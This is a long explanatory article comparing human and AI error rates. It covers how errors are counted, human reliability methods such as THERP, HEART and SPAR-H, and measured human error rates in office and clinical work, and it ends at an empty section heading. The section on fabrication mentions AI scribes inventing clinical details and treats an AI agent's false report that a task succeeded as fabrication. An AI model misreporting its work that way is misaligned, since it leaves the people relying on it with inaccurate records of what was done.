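# Human error rates, AI error rates and the delegation of work to AI agents

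## What an error rate measures

People make mistakes too, so anyone considering handing a task to an AI agent must decide how accurate the agent needs to be. An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running programs, with the result of each action shaping the next. Engineers have studied human error systematically since the 1950s. Kelly and Boring's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2009), a training course for the US nuclear regulator, reports that Sandia National Laboratories examined human error in aircraft weapons systems in that decade. Measurements of AI error are much more recent, and their units often differ from those used for human error.

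People seem to hold humans and AI to different standards. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed the radiology department of a Copenhagen hospital after an algorithm for knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient there. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, they report that staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from AI. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, which draws on 3,086 respondents in Germany, reports that they underestimated how often algorithms err in credit scoring and in predicting reoffending, and would accept even fewer errors than they estimated. These attitudes do not determine how much accuracy a task needs. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant Cook starts from the premise that "everything has an error rate" and argues that the decision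 depends on what an error costs and what it costs to check for one.

### Errors and opportunities

An action is an error only relative to a standard. In their 1980 draft reliability handbook for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, Swain and Guttmann define an error as "merely an out-of-tolerance action", where the system in which the person works sets the tolerance. The term does not imply blame. Narrower limits therefore turn more of the same behaviour into errors. A nurse who draws up 4.9 ml of a drug instead of 5 ml has made an error under a 1% tolerance but not under a 5% tolerance.

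Swain and Guttmann's basic measure is the human error probability, which applies to one defined task:

human error probability = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

If technicians set 2,000 valves and leave 6 in the wrong position, the probability of error is 0.003, or 0.3%, per valve. This quantity was earlier called the "human error rate", but the name was dropped because some readers assume that any rate is per unit of time. The phrase is still used, and in this field it usually means the share of opportunities that result in error, not the number of errors per hour.

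An opportunity is whatever unit the analyst counts, such as a keystroke, a claim, a step or a whole task. A step is one action or decision within a longer task, and analysts have some freedom to decide where it starts and ends. Kelly and Boring give the example of switching something off, which an analyst can treat as one action or as three: finding the switch, turning it, and checking that the green light has gone out.

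The arithmetic is the same for AI systems. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes AI error as the difference between a system's output and the correct output. Its example is an image recogniser that labels 98 of 100 pictures of wolves and dogs correctly, which gives an error rate of 2%. Much of the work people would like to delegate has no such answer key. A summary, for example, can omit or garble something, and can also include things nobody said.

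An AI system fabricates when it asserts a fact, a source or a result without basis. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's clinical notes. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one note gave it as Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done in clinic that day when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. An AI agent's false report that a task succeeded is a similar fabrication. The more common term, hallucination, is looser. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides hallucination into seven kinds of error, including fabricated citations, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions.

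An error rate depends on how reviewers apply the definition of an error, as well as on the definition itself. Fox and colleagues had AI models review thousands of candidate errors in the scribes' notes. On a sample of these, the same model with the same evidence upheld 9.3% of the candidates under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

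Faulty tools can distort an error count. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrected an earlier audit of 50 survey papers on language models, which had reported that 17.0% of citations were untraceable. The earlier audit had read the references from PDF files and garbled many identifiers, which made real works look fabricated. The new audit used the papers' source files and counted a reference as fabricated only if a search found no publication with its title and authors. It found a rate of 0.14%.

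### The unit of counting

Suppose that 1% of the claims in an agent's reports are wrong, and that the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim makes another neither more nor less likely. A report of 100 claims is then free of error with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37, and the chance that it contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63

If each item in a 100-item report has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 63% of reports will contain at least one mistake. A supplier who counts items could correctly call this work 1% wrong, while a customer who rejects any report with a mistake could correctly call it 63% wrong. The same calculation applies to an agent that must get many steps right in a row.

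The figure of 63% assumes that errors occur independently. With the same error rate, the share of reports affected could be as low as 1%, if all the wrong claims were in reports that were wholly wrong, or as high as 100%, if every report had exactly one. Real errors tend to cluster. İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, in only 4 of the 50 papers (8%), and two of those papers together contained eleven of the 13. If the fabrications had been scattered at random over papers of equal length, they would have appeared in eleven or twelve papers.

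The gap between units is wider at a larger scale. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The audit covered about 125.6 million references in about 2.5 million papers, so they found fabrications in about one in 31,000 references and one in 890 papers. Among papers from early 2026, the rate was one in 277 papers.

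Published error rates also differ partly because they use different units. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in earlier work. The lowest rate matches a per-sentence result from Asgari and colleagues, based on 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes that 50 doctors annotated. At that rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination if the errors were independent.

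Analysts of human error have run into the same difficulty. *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) describes a European exercise in the 1980s in which several teams estimated the probability of the same human failure. Teams that divided the task into more parts got lower probabilities, some unrealistically low, because they had not properly accounted for dependence between the parts. If an accident requires two mistakes and each has a probability of 1%, multiplying them gives one in 10,000. That is correct only if a person who makes one of the mistakes is no more likely than usual to make the other.

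### Errors made, errors that survive and errors that do harm

Swain and Guttmann warn against equating an error with its consequences. If an operator knocks over a cup of coffee and it lands on the floor instead of the control panel, they call this a "no-cost error", and they want the plant to act on it because only luck prevented damage. Other errors are recovered, meaning that someone notices and undoes them before they spoil the outcome. Kelly and Boring list self-checking, a second checker, alarms and automatic safety systems as the usual routes to recovery, and they consider most human errors inconsequential.

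When a reviewer checks the work, the catch rate is the share of existing errors that the review finds. The residual error rate is the rate that remains afterwards:

residual error rate = original error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 1% of claims are wrong and reviewers catch, say, 70% of the errors, the residual error rate is 1% × 0.3 = 0.3%, and the chance of at least one error in the report of 100 claims falls from 63% to 26%. This assumes that reviewers correct every error they find and add none of their own.

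People may not catch AI errors at the same rate as human errors. Cook points out that AI systems are built to produce plausible output, so one that gets the capital of Illinois wrong might answer Chicago but would not answer Seattle. For this reason, Fox and colleagues expect the precise calendar dates that AI scribes invented to be easy to miss, though they did not measure what clinicians catch before signing.

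Harm has to be counted separately from errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, on 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Fox and colleagues rated 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning the error could plausibly affect treatment or safety. Their filters had already removed most minor errors, so that share does not describe scribe errors in general.

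In *You Can't Count Errors*, a chapter of *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects to counting errors at all and rejects the belief that a system becomes safer whenever its error count goes down. This is a good argument against inferring safety directly from an error rate. It has less force for a narrow task in which each error has a known consequence, such as a wrong figure in an invoice.

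### Conditions for a fair comparison

A human error rate and an AI error rate are comparable only if both describe the same task in the same unit. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) advise researchers to match the individual test items and their difficulty, allow for human limits such as fatigue and fallible memory, and report who the people were. They mention one claim of better-than-human image classification that compared the AI with a single human annotator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, likewise requires reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, the resources they could use and any differences between their test and the AI's.

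Human and AI work also need to be judged by the same definition of error, which should be one that competent human work can meet. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance projects, evaluators used the work that the original client had accepted as the baseline. If the human version had minor flaws or lacked non-critical parts, they did not penalise the AI version for similar ones. Such a rule matters because human work contains errors too. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, Palm and colleagues applied the same yes-or-no question to both kinds of clinical notes and found hallucinations in 31% of those written by AI and 20% of those written by physicians.

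Whether people or AI systems score higher can depend on the time and tools each is given. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI system's scores with those of contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics. The contestants had five hours for three problems and up to 50 submissions per problem, with the best result on each part counting towards the score. The AI system had one response and one submission. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of replicating AI research papers, compared eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning with OpenAI's o1, which newer models have far overtaken. The model scored higher in the early hours, but the people were ahead after 24 hours. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a more general concern that the way researchers administer a task to people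 and to machines can hide what either can do.

An error rate also depends on whether the worker may decline to answer. Suppose one worker answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, while another declines 20 of them and gets 4 of the other 80 wrong. The second worker has the lower error rate, 5% of answers against 10%, but leaves 24 questions without a correct answer, against 10. Which worker is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a missing one. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested often filled gaps in the recording with invented details, but the researchers did not count how often the scribes flagged a gap instead.

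The last condition is when the errors are counted. Fox and colleagues counted errors in drafts, before any clinician had signed them. Comparing such a figure with the error rate of finished human records would compare unchecked work with checked work. The programming contest has a milder version of this problem, since a contestant could recover from a bad submission and the AI system could not.

### What each kind of evidence can show

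Few published error rates meet all of these conditions. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report for the US nuclear regulator, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write that "ideal data do not exist". They describe such data as having errors and opportunities for error from the same context, repeated measurements, and a variety of people and tasks.

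Expert tables, such as those in reliability handbooks, cover a wide range of tasks, but many of their values rest on judgement. Xing and colleagues state that estimates from expert panels are "not true human error data", but accept that a formal procedure can produce a usable central value and range. Field counts come from real work, but their usual weakness is a missing denominator. For example, Kelly and Boring reproduce an estimate that human error contributes to 60–87% of accidents in the airline industry. Because this is a share of accidents, it can't be used to work out how often a pilot errs per flight.

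Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, have exact denominators, but their results depend on the mix of tasks. In the scribe census, the share of notes with an error ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% depending on the source of the consultations. Paired experiments, in which people and AI systems do the same items, come closest to a fair comparison, but they often cover only a narrow task. Mathematical models use error rates for single steps to estimate error rates for long tasks, and their accuracy depends on their assumptions about whether errors at different steps are independent. Standards and contracts set a tolerable error rate, which is the highest rate an organisation accepts. Its staff may make more or fewer errors in practice.

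## Human error probabilities in reliability handbooks

Engineers began to put numbers on human error because they already had numbers for equipment. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely each chain of failures in a plant is, and some of those failures are human errors. *P-203*, a training course for the NRC (Boring and Gertman, 2016), gives an example in which operators must isolate part of a reactor's cooling system after an alarm. They fail if they do not respond to the alarm (probability 0.001), if they forget what it requires (0.001), or if they leave two valves open. The course puts the probability of leaving both valves open at 0.01 for one times 0.5 for the other, or 0.005, which brings the total to 0.007. A value as high as 0.5 makes sense if an operator who has missed one valve is likely to miss the other.

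Kelly and Boring date the first human reliability data bank to 1962 and the first symposium on the subject to 1964. The nuclear industry took up the subject in the 1970s, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident increased demand for it. Xing and colleagues count about fifty methods developed worldwide since then. THERP, HEART and SPAR-H are among the best known, and they differ mainly in how finely the analyst divides the work.

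### THERP

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in draft, and the final version followed in 1983. Boring and Gertman call THERP the most widely used method of its kind.

The analyst starts from a human failure event, meaning a human failure that disables some part of the plant, and breaks it down into subtasks by studying procedures, visiting the site and watching operators in a simulator. The calculation then goes as follows:

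1. For each subtask, the analyst finds the closest entry in the handbook's 27 tables and reads off a nominal probability, which is a generic error rate for that type of activity.
2. The analyst multiplies it by a factor between 1 and 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the worker's experience.
3. If success or failure on one subtask changes the odds on the next, the analyst adjusts the later probability for dependence.
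4. The analyst draws an event tree, which branches into success and failure at each subtask, and multiplies the probabilities along every path that ends in failure.
5. The sum of those paths is the probability of the whole event.

Suppose a technician must open a valve and then record its position, and the tables give error probabilities of 0.003 and 0.01 for the two subtasks (illustrative values). Stress doubles both, to 0.006 and 0.02. The technician can fail at the valve, with probability 0.006, or get the valve right and the record wrong, with probability 0.994 × 0.02, or about 0.020. The total is about 0.026. If a colleague notices and corrects half of the recording errors, the second probability falls to about 0.010 and the total to about 0.016.

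Each nominal value also has an error factor, which expresses how uncertain the value is. Multiplying the value by this factor gives the upper bound and dividing by it gives the lower bound, so a probability of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 has bounds of 0.0002 and 0.005.

A handbook's error probabilities are reliable only when the task matches the entry. Boring and Gertman illustrate this with a concert pianist. THERP's values for routine, repetitive tasks are 0.003 to 0.01 per operation, and the first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K. 453 has 3,996 critical keystrokes. At those rates, the pianist would make between 12 and 40 mistakes in every performance, which is too many for a professional. The entry doesn't fit because a soloist who has rehearsed one piece for months is not doing the kind of routine work it describes.

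### HEART

Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985. Instead of breaking a job into subtasks, the analyst picks whichever of nine generic tasks most resembles the whole job and adjusts that task's error probability for the conditions. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, a guide for NASA by Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006), lists the nine tasks with the probabilities below, which apply to work in perfect conditions.

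| Generic task | Nominal error probability | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35–0.97 |
| Changing or restoring a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14–0.42 |
| Complex, needing a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 |
| Fairly simple, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 |
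| Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007–0.045 |
| Changing or restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008–0.007 |
| Completely familiar and well designed, done several times an hour by a motivated expert with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 |
| Responding to a system command with the help of an automated supervisory system | 0.00002 | 0.000006–0.0009 |
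| Anything that fits no other description | 0.03 | 0.008–0.11 |

The entry for completely familiar work suits the pianist better. At 0.0004 per keystroke, the same movement would contain one or two mistakes.

HEART also has 38 error-producing conditions, each with a multiplier for its worst case. Unfamiliarity with the situation multiplies the probability by 17, shortage of time by 11, poor feedback by 4 and inadequate checking by 3. The analyst rates how strongly each condition is present, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as bad as it gets), and calculates:

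final probability = nominal probability × [(multiplier − 1) × rating + 1], with one such bracket for every condition

For example, an accounts clerk keys supplier invoices into a payment system, and an invoice counts as wrong if any figure in it is wrong. The closest generic task is the routine, highly practised one. In good conditions every rating is 0, so every bracket equals 1 and the estimate stays at 0.02, or one wrong invoice in 50.

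On the last afternoon before a payment deadline, the analyst might rate the shortage of time at 0.4. The bracket is then (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the estimate rises to 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, or one invoice in ten. If the rush also cuts short the usual checks, and the analyst rates inadequate checking at 0.5, its bracket is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2 and the estimate doubles to 0.20.

These results depend on the analyst's judgements. An analyst who rated the time pressure as the worst possible would get 0.22 from that condition alone. Another might classify keying an invoice as following a procedure with some checking, which starts from 0.003, and with the milder rating of 0.4 would get 0.015. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 15. The analyst may also count time pressure twice, since the description of the routine task already includes the word "rapid". The formula can also produce values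 above 1. For a complex task under the worst time pressure, it gives 0.16 × 11 = 1.76, which the analyst has to cap at 1.

### SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human) is a simplified method that the NRC published in 2005 for its own risk models. It uses only two nominal error rates. The rate is 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers working out what is happening and what to do about it, and 0.001 for action, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. When a task involves both, the analyst adds the two results, so the starting point is 0.011.

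The analyst then rates eight performance factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. For diagnosis, barely adequate time multiplies the error rate by 10, high stress by 2 and poor procedures by 5, while ample time can cut it to a tenth or a hundredth. If the time is inadequate or the person is unfit for duty, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1.

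With several bad ratings the product can reach or exceed 1. The three multipliers just mentioned come to 100, which would turn the diagnosis rate of 0.01 into certain failure. When three or more factors are unfavourable, the analyst therefore applies a correction, in which N is the nominal rate and C the product of the multipliers:

adjusted probability = (N × C) ÷ (N × (C − 1) + 1)

For N = 0.01 and C = 100, this gives 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.50. In the NRC's step-by-step guide, analysts finish by accounting for dependence and applying a minimum value, which prevents several good ratings from producing an unrealistically small probability.

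For the clerk, who must both interpret an invoice and key it in, SPAR-H gives 0.011 in ordinary conditions and 0.11 when time is barely adequate. These are close to HEART's 0.02 and 0.10, but the second match depends heavily on rating the time pressure at 0.4.

### Where the numbers come from

Swain and Guttmann drew their human error probabilities from nuclear plants, plant simulators, process industries, industrial and military records, field studies, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. They titled that part of the handbook "An Interim Human Performance Data Bank", and they expected the values to be good enough for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". This is a modest claim, because a table whose values are all wrong by the same factor can still rank two designs correctly.

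Where data were missing, experts estimated the error probabilities, and an NRC research project evaluated two methods for doing so. In direct numerical estimation, experts state a probability for each task. In paired comparison, they judge only which of two tasks is more prone to error, and the analyst derives a scale from many such judgements.

Later methods are often based partly on earlier ones. Boring and Gertman note that the SPAR-H values derive from THERP. Chandler and colleagues trace the values in CREAM, another method in use at NASA, to expert judgement and four older sources, including Swain and Guttmann's handbook. They knew of no empirical validation of CREAM's results. Agreement between two of these methods may therefore only reflect a shared original estimate.

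HEART has been checked more thoroughly. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched about 25,000 papers and other items for studies that isolated one error-producing condition, had at least ten participants per experimental condition, used people representative of the working population, and reported errors, not just reaction times. Only 180 papers qualified. They kept 32 of HEART's 38 error-producing conditions unchanged, revised six and added two. The multiplier for time pressure stayed at about 11, while the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures rose from 1.2 to 3 and the one for high emotional stress from 1.3 to 2. The new conditions were distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4, and time of day, with a multiplier of 2.4 between the best hour (around four in the afternoon) and the worst (around three in the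 morning).

The result of 32 out of 38 is less reassuring than it sounds, because Bell and Williams kept a multiplier either if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it. They say that nobody has done the research for some conditions. The revised multiplier for having more people present than the job needs is based partly on one study of driving tests, in which candidates failed 1.29 times as often when another candidate was in the car. Williams also devised the method under review, and Williams's own firm provided part of the funding. The review did not settle the nine nominal probabilities either. Bell and Williams describe these probabilities as apparently well supported, but they found another 160 papers that might be relevant and want the ranges examined further.

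The NRC responded to the shortage of data with IDHEAS-DATA, the draft collection by Xing and colleagues. They acknowledge that many conventional methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. They gathered error data through a large literature review covering nuclear operations and simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement, and arranged the data in 27 tables. Three tables give base error rates for unfamiliar situations, incomplete or unreliable information, and complex tasks. Another 17 cover the effects of other conditions, such as noise, multitasking, mental fatigue and poor procedures. The rest cover topics such as the lowest error rates that people achieve, the combined effect of several conditions, dependence and recovery.

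The collection groups its data by mental task rather than by plant equipment. The NRC method built on it, IDHEAS-ECA, divides any human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. These categories are far easier to apply to office work than a table of valve operations. The tables also keep the source data, so a reader can see whether a number came from a control room, a laboratory or a panel of experts.

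### Tests against simulator crews

A direct way to test these methods is to have analysts predict how often real operators will fail, and then watch the operators. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) did this with 14 licensed crews in a full-scope reactor simulator at Halden, Norway. Each crew faced an easier and a harder version of two emergencies, a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater. The study defined 15 human failure events in these scenarios, and 13 teams of analysts predicted their probabilities using methods that included versions of THERP, HEART and SPAR-H. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions, and those who reviewed the predictions did not yet know how the crews had done.

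All 14 crews identified and isolated the ruptured steam generator in the easier version. In the harder version, where the radiation indicators had also failed, 7 of the 14 did not.

The predicted probabilities for the same event also differed significantly from method to method, even though every team had the same detailed description. Some teams gave low probabilities to the events that crews found hardest. In many cases the predicted order of difficulty did not match the observed one, and some teams' estimates for very easy and very hard events differed by less than a factor of ten. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated the probabilities, so a regulator can't correct the estimates by adding a margin. Some teams correctly identified what would trouble the crews but did not reflect this in their probabilities.

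Predictions from such methods are commonly judged by whether they fall within a factor of ten of the observed rate. With 14 crews, this test is easy to pass when many crews fail and impossible to apply when none do. For the event that half the crews failed, any prediction of 0.05 or more would pass, and a lower one would be badly wrong. For the event that nobody failed, the observed rate is zero, but no failures in 14 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 19% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so the crews' record cannot show whether 0.1 or 0.0001 is the better prediction. The study therefore gives more weight to the difficult events, where it found the most notable misses. The experiment barely tests the small probabilities that make up much of the handbooks.

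In the study's loss-of-feedwater scenarios, some crews failed to start an emergency cooling procedure before the steam generators ran dry, but all of them started it in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. Most teams of analysts had followed THERP in assuming dependence, meaning that a crew that failed at the first opportunity would be more likely to fail at the next. As the situation changed, the crews received new information that outweighed whatever had misled them at first.

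The NRC did not examine whether two teams using the same method would reach the same answer. A European exercise in the 1980s, described by Boring and Joe, offers some evidence that they might not. In the first phase, the teams did not identify the same failures, which made their results hard to compare. In the second, they all assessed one defined failure but still modelled it in considerably different ways. For the third phase, the organisers prescribed both the task breakdown and the event tree.

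### How the breakdown changes the total

A finer breakdown lowered the totals in the European exercise, but it can also raise them. The direction depends on how the parts combine.

Splitting a task into parts raises the estimated error probability if every part must go right. Suppose the clerk's invoice has ten fields. An analyst who treats the invoice as one routine task gets 0.02 from HEART, while one who treats each field as a separate routine task, with independent errors, gets 1 − 0.98^10, or about 0.18. HEART has no explicit procedure for dividing a task, so the analyst has to decide which approach is right.

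Splitting a task into steps lowers the estimated error probability when several steps must fail together. An analyst might multiply the probability of a keying error (0.02) by the probability that a final check misses it (say, 0.1) to get 0.002. But if the clerk checks the entry against the same misread invoice, the actual probability could be close to 0.02.

In *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events*, Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) used a computer simulation of operators during a power failure at a nuclear plant. It calculated an error probability for each of about 25 steps in each of two phases of the emergency, averaging about 0.0028 per step in one phase and 0.0041 in the other. They proposed using the mean or median of the steps as the error probability for the whole phase. But if an error at any one step were enough to fail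 the phase, and errors were independent, the probabilities would be about 0.07 and 0.10, about 24 times higher. Taking an average is reasonable only if operators recover from nearly all errors at individual steps, or if nearly all are harmless. Boring and colleagues note that only some step-level errors have consequences, but their averages don't include an estimate of how many. They describe the work as a first attempt and suggest validating such figures against empirical data.

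### Use in a comparison with AI

Most of the evidence behind these tables comes from control rooms and similar workplaces. The NRC regards the results of its simulator study as valid mainly for control room actions. THERP has a few entries that resemble desk work, such as recording a reading, doing arithmetic or preparing written procedures, but most concern displays, alarms, switches and valves. HEART applies to a wider range of work. Bell and Williams insist that it is not specific to the nuclear industry and cite its use on data entry for radiotherapy.

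The handbooks give the least coverage to the errors that matter most in a comparison with AI. Boring and Joe note that these methods handle errors of omission, such as skipping a step, better than errors of commission, where someone does something wrong. They find no widely accepted way to quantify errors of commission that come from faulty reasoning rather than a slip of the hand. Much of the office work that people might hand to an AI agent, such as summarising a contract or choosing a supplier, goes wrong through faulty reasoning. None of THERP's tables covers a worker who makes up a source, so they provide no human rate to compare with an AI system's rate of fabrication.

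The handbooks also concentrate on people at the controls, although other people's errors can matter more. Boring and Joe cite an analysis of safety-significant events at nuclear plants that identified 270 human errors. Latent errors, which have no effect until something else goes wrong, were four times as common as errors with immediate effects. Latent errors tend to come from designers, managers and maintenance staff, some of whom work at desks.

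The tables are still useful for checking whether a claimed error rate is plausible. Boring and Gertman put ordinary human performance at one error in 100 to one in 1,000 opportunities, and exceptionally good performance at one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. A claim that office staff make one error per million entries therefore raises the question of how the errors were counted. The multipliers show that a human error rate measured on a quiet morning may be several times too low for work done under a deadline. The multipliers can't be applied to an AI agent, because they come from studies of people.

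Handbook values are too imprecise to show whether a person or an AI agent is more accurate when their error rates are close. Suppose an AI agent gets 1% of invoices wrong in a test. HEART's central estimate for a clerk doing the same work is 2%, but the range is 0.7% to 4.5% even in good conditions, so the clerk might well be more accurate. To find out, a company would have to count the clerk's errors on the same invoices.

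## Human errors counted in real work

Researchers have counted human errors in work that resembles what people now delegate to AI agents: typing data into a database, building a spreadsheet, carrying out a written order, copying figures out of research papers and citing sources. The error rates range from about 0.3% of typed fields to about 17% of cited claims. Each rate depends on who counted the errors, what they took as the correct answer, and whether the workers had a chance to correct their mistakes before the count.

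### Data entry

The largest collection of data entry error rates comes from clinical research, where staff copy patients' results into databases. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed the data from a structured form, 0.29% of fields were wrong, or about one in 345. When two people typed the same form independently and a third settled the differences, the rate was 0.14%. For medical record abstraction, in which staff search a patient's notes for the values a study needs, the rate was 6.57%. This is more than 20 times the rate for one person typing, probably because the reader has to decide which of several entries in the notes is right.

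The original researchers checked their databases against different sources, such as the medical record, an earlier copy of the data or a repeat interview, and used different counting rules. Some treated a date as wrong unless it matched exactly, while others allowed a few days either way. Some left empty fields out of the denominator. Garza and colleagues report that such choices can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. Garza and colleagues also combined counts from before and after data cleaning, and they suspect that teams with low error rates were more likely to publish them. The single-entry rates ranged from 0.04% to 6.5%.

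*Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* describes the manual transfer of 1,100 values from lung function test records. Despite double entry, six values (0.5%) were wrong. The rate was low, but two of the errors were in patients' record numbers and two were in test dates, which could have attached a result to the wrong person or the wrong day.

A whole record is much more likely to contain an error than a single field is. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports on four sites where staff entered the data twice and software listed the differences. Before corrections, 0.015% to 2.12% of values were wrong, depending on the site, but 7.85% to 44.23% of participants' records had at least one wrong value. At one site, staff entered about 1,000 values per participant and got 1.5% of them wrong. All of these errors were in 44% of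 the records, which had an average of 35 each. If the errors had been scattered at random, almost every record would have contained some.

### Spreadsheets

Building a spreadsheet involves typing and working out what to calculate. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone on set tasks. On average, 3.9% of the cells they produced were wrong. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had set the tasks, and they counted the errors left in the finished spreadsheets after any checks by the participants.

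Mistyping causes only a minority of spreadsheet errors. In one of Panko's experiments, 45% of errors were in logic, such as a wrong formula, and 31% were omissions of something the calculation needed. The other 23% were mechanical, such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell.

Panko lists 85 finished spreadsheets in real use that auditors, most of them from commercial firms, inspected intensively, usually over several days each. The auditors found errors in 94% of them. The three spreadsheets with a published cell error rate had errors in 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5% of cells.

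These two kinds of result are consistent. If 100 cells feed into one total and 3.9% of cells are wrong, independently of each other, the total has a 98% chance of including at least one wrong cell. Many real spreadsheets are far larger. Panko cites a census of two organisations whose 65,806 spreadsheets averaged more than 4,000 formulas each.

The auditors' sample may not be typical. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) notes that companies may send auditors the spreadsheets they already suspect, or the most useful ones, which colleagues may have checked more closely than usual. It also gives wider ranges from Panko's earlier collections, with errors in 0.38% to 2.5% of cells in field audits and 1.1% to 21% in laboratory studies.

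Auditors also have to decide whether to count a copied error once or in every cell where it appears. Panko and Halverson argued for counting it once, in the cell where it arose, according to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008). *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) reports that 3.03% of the non-empty cells in 78 spreadsheets were wrong, a rate that includes copies. The 1,832 errors came from 109 distinct mistakes, and counting each mistake once over the same cells would give a rate of about 0.18%.

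The share of spreadsheets with a serious error is less certain. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) describes interviews in which two heads of auditing practices independently gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". The accountancy firm KPMG found errors that would matter to decision makers in 91% of the spreadsheets it examined. The figures differ mainly because "would matter" is a much lower threshold than "show stopper".

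### Dispensing and giving medicines

Hospital and pharmacy staff work from a written order, so an observer can usually tell whether they followed it. *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (2023), a meta-analysis of 62 studies worldwide, estimates the dispensing error rate at 1.6%. Estimates from individual studies ranged from 0 to 33.3%. Most of the studies divided errors by the number of items dispensed, but some divided them by doses or by patients. *Medication errors in community pharmacies*, a systematic review, lists 18 studies that did not state a denominator.

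At the next stage, when a nurse gives the medicine to a patient, researchers usually count errors by direct observation. A trained observer accompanies nurses on their rounds and compares each dose with the doctor's order. The count therefore covers errors that remain after the pharmacy's checks and the nurse's own.

The measured rate of drug administration errors depends heavily on whether mistimed doses count. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a systematic review, reports a median error rate of 25.2% across 15 studies when doses more than an hour off schedule count as errors. Without timing errors, the median was 5.5% in studies of oral medicines and 9.8% in studies of injected ones. A more recent review, *Drug administration errors in Latin America*, reports medians of 32% with timing errors and 9.7% without.

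Counting timing errors can make an even larger difference within one hospital. In *The impact of a novel medication scanner on administration errors*, observers watched nurses give 1,069 doses before the hospital introduced the scanner. They recorded errors equal to 69.1% of doses with timing errors included and 4.77% without them. The figures without timing errors are usually more suitable for comparison with an AI agent, because a company can measure delay separately from accuracy.

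Most of these errors do little damage. *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital* reported errors in 27.6% of doses, or 7.5% without timing errors. Of all the errors, 6% were judged serious, or about 1.7% of doses.

In *Prevalence of medication administration errors in hospitalized adults*, Azar, Raffoul and colleagues tried to find out why error rates vary so much between hospitals. Grouping 33 studies by country, ward, type of medicine or route of administration did not explain the variation. They then divided the studies into those with high and low error rates, and found that the two groups tended to calculate the rates with different denominators. The choice of denominator may therefore explain some of the variation, but dividing studies by their results and then looking for a difference is a weak test.

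### Data extraction for systematic reviews

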